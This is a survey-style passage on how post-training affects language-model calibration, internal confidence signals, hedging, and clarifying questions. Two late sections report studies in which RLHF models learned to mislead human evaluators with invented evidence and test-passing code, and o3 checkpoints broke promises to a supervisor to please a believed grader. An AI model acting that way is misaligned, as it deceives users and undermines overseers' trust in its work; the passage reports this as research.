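Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration, at least on questions that resemble the fine-tuning data. RLHF, DPO and RLVR use other losses, and the theory doesn't predict whether they preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and a version that had DPO on top of that. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

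Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a longer pipeline in *The Alignment Paradox*. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after each training stage, starting from its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each version answered the same 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more.

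The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. It gives the share of those confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Answers at 95% confidence or more | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% of all answers | 63 | 4.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 28.4% | 852 | 13.5% |

Confident errors became 13.5 times as common because the final model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base model, and those answers were wrong about three times as often. Only the higher error rate is evidence of miscalibration, since a model that had learned more facts would also give more confident answers. In a calibrated model, at most 5% of answers given with at least 95% confidence should be wrong. Of the four versions, only the base model meets this standard, though more than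 86% of the final model's confident answers were still right.

The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Different tables imply 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model. Accuracy falls between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 in one table but rises in another. In all of the tables, the number of confident errors increases after post-training.

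The two studies seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning. It did little harm in the Mistral family but quadrupled the number of confident errors in Tülu 3. Much of the difference is due to what the studies measured. Nakkiran and colleagues looked at calibration across the whole range of confidence, while Huang and colleagues looked at the top of it. In the fine-tuned Tülu 3, 14.4% of answers were confident and 8% of those were wrong, so confident answers can add at most 0.144 × 0.08, or about 0.01, to the expected calibration error (ECE). That would barely show in a plot of the whole range. The models were also fine-tuned on different data, Tülu 3 on a mix of about 940,000 examples and the Mistral model on a set of dialogues.

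Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral family, where the number of confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. These numbers are hard to interpret because the answers also got longer, from about 3 tokens in the base model to 10 to 12 after fine-tuning and 29 to 41 after DPO. In a full sentence, much of the average token probability comes from words such as "The" and "is", whose probabilities have little to do with the fact in question. As a check, Huang and colleagues measured how spread out the probabilities were for the first token alone. This doesn't solve the problem for the Mistral family, because the first token of a sentence is often just "The". It is a reasonable check for Tülu 3, whose answers stayed at about 3 tokens, and there the spread narrowed at every stage.

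### The chat format's share

Chat models normally receive a question wrapped in the special markers that they learned in fine-tuning, while base models receive plain text. A comparison between the two can therefore mix up the effects of training and format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested chat models only in the chat format, and asks whether they are miscalibrated without it. (The chat format also presents an answer as the model's own, which by itself raises confidence.)

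Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on three pairs of models. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a chat model in the chat format, and 108 as a chat model with a plain question, so only 15% of the increase remained without the chat format. The figure was 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. The format therefore accounted for about half of the increase or more in all three pairs, and these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that the changed parameters account for most of it. The chat markers affect confidence through what post-training has taught the model to do after them, so the format isn't a separate cause. But a chat model's probabilities can be much less inflated outside a chat.

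### More DPO, more confident errors

Finished checkpoints may differ in more than their training method, so Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of DPO directly. They trained a Mistral-7B chat model on preference pairs for up to ten passes through the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%, and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391.

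The DPO loss, −log σ(z), helps to explain this. Here z is the scaled gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the loss keeps falling as z grows, without reaching a minimum. If raters judged the same pair many times and split 60/40, the opposing votes would stop z at a finite value. But preference datasets mostly contain one verdict per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as a 100/0 split, so every further pass can still lower the loss by widening the gap.

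When the researchers capped z, with a lower cap where the reference model was less certain, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. This is good evidence that the growing gap caused the extra confident errors. But ECE still rose with the cap, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, so the gap wasn't the only problem. Ordinary DPO runs use far fewer passes, and the first pass made little difference here, which suggests that the experiment exaggerates the effect of a normal run on a model that has already been through post-training.

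### Rewards for being right

RLVR doesn't use raters or preference pairs, but Tülu 3 still made 37% more confident errors after RLVR than before. Correctness rewards can increase confident errors even if every check is accurate.

Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

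0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Expected reward is highest at q = 1, so the best policy always writes A. The next-token loss is instead lowest at q = 0.7. A KL penalty lowers the optimal q only slightly. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes A 70% of the time, the optimal policy still writes A 99% of the time.

This benefits a user who wants a single answer. A model that writes A 70% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while one that always writes A is right in 70%. But the second model's probabilities no longer show that 30% of its answers will be wrong. Plain RLVR doesn't reward a model for keeping that information, although some of the newer methods that *CALIBER* (2026) compares add a reward for calibration.

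Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the training methods more directly. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with GRPO and one with DPO. Each DPO pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one, so the choice between them did not depend on raters' preferences. The seven test tasks ranged from yes/no questions to school maths. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

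| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both. The discrepancy arises because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident before the experiment began. In the table, supervised fine-tuning removed most of this overconfidence, while GRPO and DPO left most of it in place. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy.

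Nearly all of the drop in AUROC under DPO comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six tasks hardly changed. The model gets about 94% of GSM8K right, so this result depends on a small number of wrong answers.

Supervised fine-tuning had an advantage here that it lacks in a normal pipeline, because the training data covered both the seven test tasks and the question of whether an answer was correct. The model was therefore trained to make the same judgement that the researchers later measured. This fits the theory, which gives reason to expect calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Tülu 3 lacked this advantage because it was fine-tuned on general data and then tested on trivia questions.

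### Before and after the reasoning

A reasoning model can be unsure at the start of a problem and sure at the end, so it matters when its confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, one by RLVR with GRPO, and one by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. They tested all three on four sets of competition and other maths problems.

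They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few next tokens. They then checked whether this measure, taken before the model began reasoning, could separate the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. The starting model had an average AUROC of 0.594, a little better than guessing. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.526, and distillation raised it to 0.644. After RLVR it was 0.320. A value below 0.5 means the ranking was reversed, so this model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail. The reversal was also clear on the large MATH500 set (0.255), so it isn't just noise from the small competition sets.

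The order changed after the reasoning. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence, and took a majority vote among them. Compared with a vote among all solutions, this raised the RLVR model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Towards the end, the distilled model's confidence became higher on wrong solutions than on right ones.

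This does not necessarily contradict the Tülu 3 results, in which RLVR produced the most confident errors of any stage. The trivia answers in those results were about three tokens long and came with no reasoning, so they resemble the start of a maths solution more than its end. The two studies also measure different things. Li and colleagues test only whether confidence ranks right solutions above wrong ones, so a model could pass while being far too confident on every problem. Their measure of confidence before reasoning also has a weakness. The first token of a solution is usually a stock opening, so its probability may depend more on the model's usual phrasing than on the difficulty of the problem.

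The fine-tuned model's poor ranking before reasoning is probably due to its training data, which contained only correct solutions. Learning to match the frequencies in a dataset without failures doesn't teach a model how often it will fail.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose a cause of overconfident answers that doesn't involve raters. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better.

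Scoring answers without penalizing errors can have a large effect on a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 12 more right and scores 72. With a penalty of one point for each error, the guesser would drop to 60 + 12 − 28 = 44, while the model that abstains would stay at 60.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

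Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Because the instructions state the threshold, a model can do well at every level by comparing it with its own estimate. With a hidden penalty, a model would have to guess how cautious to be.

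The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much it affects real models, because the paper doesn't train a model under both kinds of grading and compare the results. Benchmarks can influence a model indirectly, when developers choose the training recipe that scores best. RLVR can do so more directly, since its usual reward is the same 1 or 0.

The argument also doesn't explain why a model should sound sure, only why it should answer. If a program extracts only the final answer, "I'm only about 30% sure, but my best guess is 1912" gets the same score as "1912". This kind of all-or-nothing grading penalizes abstention but not hedging. The absence of hedges needs a further cause, such as reward models that score them lower, or a grader that gives no credit to answers with uncertain wording.

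### How much of the loss comes from preference training

Only the Tülu 3 study measured all four points of a full pipeline, so it gives the best available estimate of each stage's contribution. Of the 789 confident errors that post-training added, 195 appeared with supervised fine-tuning, 363 (46%) with DPO and 231 with RLVR. The share of confident answers that were wrong is closer to a measure of calibration, and DPO accounts for 38% of the rise in that share, slightly less than supervised fine-tuning at 42%. In the Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, most of the loss of calibration came with DPO, but that pipeline had no RLVR stage.

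Preference training seems to have caused a large part of the loss in these models, somewhat under half in Tülu 3 and more in Mistral. These shares are specific to each model's training recipe and may depend on the order of the stages, so they can't be applied to GPT-4 or any current commercial model.

The overconfidence that comes from DPO can't all be attributed to raters who prefer confident answers. The DPO loss widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers whatever the reason for the preference, and Xie and colleagues' DPO model stayed overconfident after training on pairs that differed in correctness. Isolating the raters' contribution would require running DPO from the same checkpoint once on human preferences and once on correctness labels for the same questions, then comparing the two models' calibration. None of these studies did that. They also measured probabilities,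 not wording, so a preference for confident wording could affect what a model writes much more than it affects any figure reported here.

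## Whether the model misjudges itself or has learned to sound sure

Researchers try to tell the misjudgement and reward explanations apart by looking for a quantity in the model's activations or repeated samples that is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

### What each explanation predicts

If the strict form of the misjudgement explanation is right, every internal measure would have an AUROC near 0.5, meaning that none could separate the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. If the reward explanation is right, some internal measure would have an AUROC well above 0.5, and the model's stated confidence would rank the same answers less well than that measure does.

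Ranking is only part of the problem. A missing signal can explain why a model gives all its answers the same confidence, but it can't explain why that confidence is 90% when only 60% of them are right. For the level, write s for average stated confidence, c for the average internal estimate and a for accuracy. Then

s − a = (s − c) + (c − a)

The first bracket is overstatement and the second is misjudgement. Calculating either requires a value for c, and the result depends heavily on which internal quantity a researcher uses.

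### Signals inside the network

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applied one to an 8-billion-parameter model that answers forecasting questions. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the model's stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

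However, a low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers train the probe on answers labeled right or wrong, so even a probe that found no signal could get a low ECE by always predicting the model's average accuracy.

Better ranking can't arise that way. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes that reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

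A probe's success on unfamiliar questions is also hard to explain without a real signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe only on TriviaQA, and it stayed calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, the ECE of the stated confidence more than doubled. On maths problems, the probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones, but its percentages no longer matched the accuracy. The signal was most reliable about 60 to 65% of the way through the network. On new kinds of question, it weakened towards the output layers, as one would expect if the information is lost before it reaches the text.

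For these models, then, the strict misjudgement explanation is wrong. But an AUROC of 0.7 means that in 30% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scores the wrong one higher. A simple probe, at least, cannot distinguish many errors from correct answers using the model's internal states, and misjudgement remains the better explanation for those errors.

### The disconnect starts in base models

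If a model's internal confidence signal doesn't reach its text, that is a readout failure, but reward didn't necessarily cause it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the same failure in base models, which have had no preference training.

Researchers had three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and used the share of right answers as the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, although it used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

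Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles too, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random groups. As far as these tests show, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to the signal that predicted their accuracy.

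The percentages in pretraining text describe other people's confidence or the chance of rain, so next-token training does little to tie a base model's written "80%" to the model's own accuracy.

Post-training seems to have raised stated confidence. Average stated confidence was 88% for the chat versions of Qwen and Llama, but stayed below 67% and 52%, respectively, for their base versions on all four datasets. For the chat version of Mistral, it was 63%, which is within the base version's range. The comparison is rough because the chat models may also have been more accurate.

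Miao and Ungar then changed stated confidence directly. They took the average difference between the activations behind high and low stated confidence on the same question, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. A difference vector from a base model also worked on the chat version, where it moved Llama's average confidence anywhere from 11% to 96%. Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set the multiple for each question. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Because the probe in effect sets the stated confidence, this last experiment shows that the failure can be repaired from outside, but gives little evidence about whether a model could learn to do this on its own.

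In the same experiment, the result depends heavily on the choice of c. The token probabilities of the models' answers had an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75, far worse than that of their stated confidence. This is probably because, once a model has written out its working, it gives the final number a probability close to 1, even if the working is wrong. If c is the token probability, these models state less confidence than they have and the whole gap is misjudgement, whereas if c is the probe's estimate, nearly the whole gap is a failure to express that estimate.

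### More confidence in its own answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested stated confidence without looking inside the network. They showed six open-weight chat models a multiple-choice question from MMLU with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and once in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options of every question and asked for confidence in three ways. The table shows how much higher the models' confidence was when the answer appeared as their own.

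| How they asked | Confidence, six open models (points) | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 | +0.098 | +7.6 |
| A percentage | +18.1 | +0.179 | +11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +0.261 | +22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 135 to 243% for the user's answers, depending on the method, and 198 to 315% for the model's own. The model is therefore overconfident even about the user's answers, and more so about its own.

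A model that reported a fixed estimate of an answer's accuracy would give the same number in both versions, so the result suggests that stated confidence also depends on something else. The clearest cases are wrong answers in which the model stated almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as its own. In these cases, the model evidently had enough information to reject the answer.

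But factors other than reward could produce the difference. The chat models got between 58% and 83% of these questions right, whereas random guessing would get 25%. In normal use, then, a model's choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is right. It misleads here only because the researchers presented answers they had supplied as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning could also teach models to trust their own answers if the assistant in the example dialogues is mostly right and seldom takes anything back. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

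The first row of the table uses the probability of a token, which many researchers would accept as an internal estimate. This also rose by 16 points, so ownership may change the estimate itself as well as the report of it.

Whatever the cause, a simple remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. The gains on MMLU probably overstate the benefit, because only a quarter of the answers in that test were right, so almost anything that lowers confidence brings it closer to accuracy. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, the reframing lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.14 on average, but it made almost no difference for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, the larger models of their families in the test.

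### A default of high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce high stated confidence. They had two small chat models (3 billion parameters each) answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they replaced the text in the assistant's turn with the correct answer and measured how much this changed the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

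On one group of questions, the models were less confident in the correct answer than in an error of their own. Both answers were presented as the model's own, so a preference for its own answers can't explain the difference. This result is consistent with misjudgement. However, these questions were selected because they showed the effect, and on others the correct answer raised confidence or made little difference.

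They traced the effect in these cases to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three datasets. The components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may make the model highly confident by default. When the researchers subtracted the overconfident direction from the activations of the top ten components, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

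The Llama figure may be less impressive than it looks. The researchers also report a Brier score of 0.161 at that setting. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right 20% of the time and always writes "20%" would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. If Llama's accuracy was near 20%, the intervention may mostly have lowered its confidence to about the same low level for every answer.

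*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that stated confidence is more meaningful. A representation of confidence forms while the model answers, before anything in the prompt asks for a rating, and the model retrieves it later. This representation also carries information that token probabilities lack. The two findings are compatible if the model does evaluate its answer but rates it too highly. For example, it might judge how well the answer fits the question, and a wrong answer can fit very well. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found something similar when models worked from corrupted input. Their activations clearly showed the corruption, but their stated confidence acted as a simple check on whether the final answer looked plausible.

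### Do hedges follow an internal estimate?

Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so its unprompted hedges matter more to them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one missing a key detail. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

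Only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". The rest of the unhedged ones were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "generally", which the researchers did not count as a hedge. Rathi and colleagues found that people rely heavily on plain statements, so these answers are still a problem for users.

Models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), and the difference remained after controlling for differences between questions and between models. If the models had no internal signal of whether they were right, or if none of it reached the text, the two rates should have been about equal. But a hedge was of little use as a warning. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the AUROC was 0.56. Sadi and colleagues didn't measure any internal signal, so they can't say how much of it failed to reach the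 text. Their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared hedges with an internal measure in 13 models. A model may use "perhaps" differently from people, so they let each model define its own vocabulary. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and computed

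confidence = 1 − (share of the new answers that contradict the sentence)

The meaning of a phrase is then the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, "I think" means 0.7 for that model.

The models used these phrases poorly, because the phrases' meanings were close together and changed from one task to the next. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the meanings was only 8 to 29% of their mean. A phrase's meaning on one dataset predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

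The order of the phrases was more stable, but mainly because the comparison included sentences without a hedge. Excluding those sentences lowered the rank correlation between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So models can often tell when a hedge is appropriate, but their choice between "probably" and "possibly" means little. The test measures whether models can hedge appropriately more than whether they usually do, because the prompt told them to mark their uncertainty.

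This measure also can't detect misjudgement. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample gets a confidence of 1, so it passes if it states that answer without hedging. Post-training that sharpens a model's distribution makes such repeated errors more likely.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

These comparisons don't show what reward does during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024) tested that directly with two 7-billion-parameter models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general votes from a public arena and the other on human judgements of this task. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code.

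They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
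| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. After RLHF, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. So most of the effect came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

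This is strong evidence that reward can make wrong answers more convincing, but the study didn't measure hedges or stated confidence, and the models may have "believed" what they argued. A probe that had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on the RLHF model. This is only weak evidence that the model misjudged itself, because the researchers built the probe from true and false replies to questions such as whether the model was a helpful AI. The probe might miss an ordinary mistake about a passage even if the network contained some sign of the mistake.

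In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model adapts to what it believes its grader wants. They made two copies of each checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

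| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. On 14 coding tests about harmless matters such as the choice of quotation marks, later checkpoints also, on average, sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

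The reward explanation applies even to a model with no concept of a grader, because training makes confident answers more likely if they score higher. The o3 result adds the possibility that a model sounds sure because it expects a grader to like that. Its tone could then depend on whether it thinks it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, and they limit their claims to those kinds of task. Using documents about a grader that rewards or punishes hedging would extend the method to tone.

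### Why a mixture fits best

The reward explanation can't account for base models whose stated confidence already fails to track their accuracy, but it explains much better how confident models sound. Reward models penalise hedges even on wrong answers, and when Leng and colleagues replaced a biased reward model, the trained model's stated confidence changed. Misjudgement explains the errors that probes can't find. Post-training probably makes this misjudgement worse, since the token probabilities of open models became more overconfident through DPO and RLVR.

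So a mixture is more plausible than either explanation alone, but nobody can yet say how much each contributes. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF versions of one model. If researchers used the same questions and a probe at every stage, a steady AUROC alongside rising stated confidence would suggest that the model had learned to sound sure, while a falling AUROC would suggest that it had become worse at judging itself.

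The proportions matter because the remedies differ. If the network holds a usable signal of whether its answer is right, a better reward could teach the model to express it. Without that signal, the model can at best state lower confidence for that whole class of questions or look the answer up.

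## Why assistants offer more help but seldom ask for clarification

A model that is unsure of a fact can hedge or look it up. If it is unsure what the user wants, it can ask. Chat assistants seldom ask for clarification, although many of their answers end with a question.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil eggs. The assistant asks whether the yolks should be soft or hard, and the user says soft. The assistant replies that this takes six minutes and adds, "Would you like me to suggest some toppings for toast?" The question about yolks is a clarifying question, because the right answer depends on the user's reply. The question about toast is a closing offer, and the user's reply to it doesn't change how long the eggs need.

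An assistant can also answer first and ask for clarification afterwards, for example by giving the boiling time for soft eggs and then asking whether the user wanted hard ones. A study that looks only at how answers end may therefore put clarifying questions and closing offers in the same category.

### What a rater sees in a single turn

A rater usually judges only the assistant's next message. When comparing a clarifying question with a finished answer, the rater never sees the better answer that the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore favour complete answers, even presumptuous ones, and that models rarely ask for clarification as a result.

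The egg example shows how this could happen even if nobody dislikes questions. Suppose 60% of people want soft eggs and 40% want hard ones. An assistant that replies "six minutes" satisfies 60% of them, while one that asks first can satisfy everyone but needs an extra message. If the same people rate the two replies, those who want soft eggs pick "six minutes" and those who want hard eggs pick the question. The direct answer wins 60% of comparisons, although asking would have satisfied more people. Training with a small β would then amplify this 60/40 split until the model almost never asked.

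Raters who judge responses to other people's requests may favour the finished answer even more, since either reading of the request can look acceptable to them. The all-or-nothing benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise also discourage clarifying questions, which earn 0 points, just like "I don't know".

Unlike a clarifying question, a closing offer of help comes after the answer instead of replacing it, so a rater who doesn't care about the offer has no reason to mark the answer down.

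### Early evidence from preference data

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were teaching, persuading or emotionally supporting someone. For each message the teacher, persuader or supporter had written, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version from the conversation so far. In the emotional-support dialogues, people asked a clarifying question in 3.1% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did. In teaching, the figures were 3.8% and 0.6%. People rarely asked either, so a good assistant need not ask often. The gap was larger for follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other person has said. In emotional support, these appeared in 28% of people's messages and 11% of the model's.

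To find the cause, researchers trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. They measured how closely the model's use of questions and acknowledgements matched where people had used them in the same conversations. More fine-tuning made no clear difference, but more DPO made the match worse. DPO's effect on how often the model asks questions is less clear. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages in the fine-tuned model to 16% in the DPO model, but clarifying questions, at 0.5% and 0.9% respectively, were too rare to show a change.

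The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, the dataset rated by GPT-4. In it, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, then in pairs where only one answer had a question, that answer would be preferred about 42% of the time. These figures include every kind of question, from clarifying questions to closing offers, and don't show whether GPT-4 disliked the questions themselves or whether weaker answers happened to contain more of them.

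### Judging a question by the later answer

Zhang and colleagues tested a way around the single-turn problem. They used factual questions for which human annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one that a different user wanted. Their method scores a candidate clarifying question in three steps:

1. A simulated user, who knows which answer they want, replies to the question.
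2. A model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
3. The question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted.

A direct answer is scored the same way, but without the extra turn, and is preferred if the scores are tied. In the egg example, asking would score 1 and "six minutes" would score 0.6, so asking would be the preferred response in the pair. If everyone wanted soft eggs, both would score 1 and the direct answer would be preferred.

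They then trained three models with DPO on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they also ranked the same candidate questions with an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the final answers match the ones the simulated users wanted.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
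| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO judged by later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO judged by later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging each question by the later answer produced better questions than the ordinary reward model did, by 4 to 6 points. But the reward model only compared one question with another, so this result doesn't show that single-turn raters prefer an answer to a question. The models in the last row are more relevant because they could either ask or answer. DPO raised the share of cases in which they asked from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, and from about 40% to about 60% for the other two.

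These models were still poor at knowing when to ask. Llama 2's choices about whether to ask matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, while asking equally often but at random would have matched 52.1%. Asking also improved the answers to questions that annotators had labelled as clear. Part of that gain may come from the simulated users. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the wanted answer, but a user who knows the answer can still give hints that a real user couldn't.

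### Newer models still answer first

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to notice ambiguity or notice it and answer anyway. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge the questions, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, even the Claude models, which sought clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

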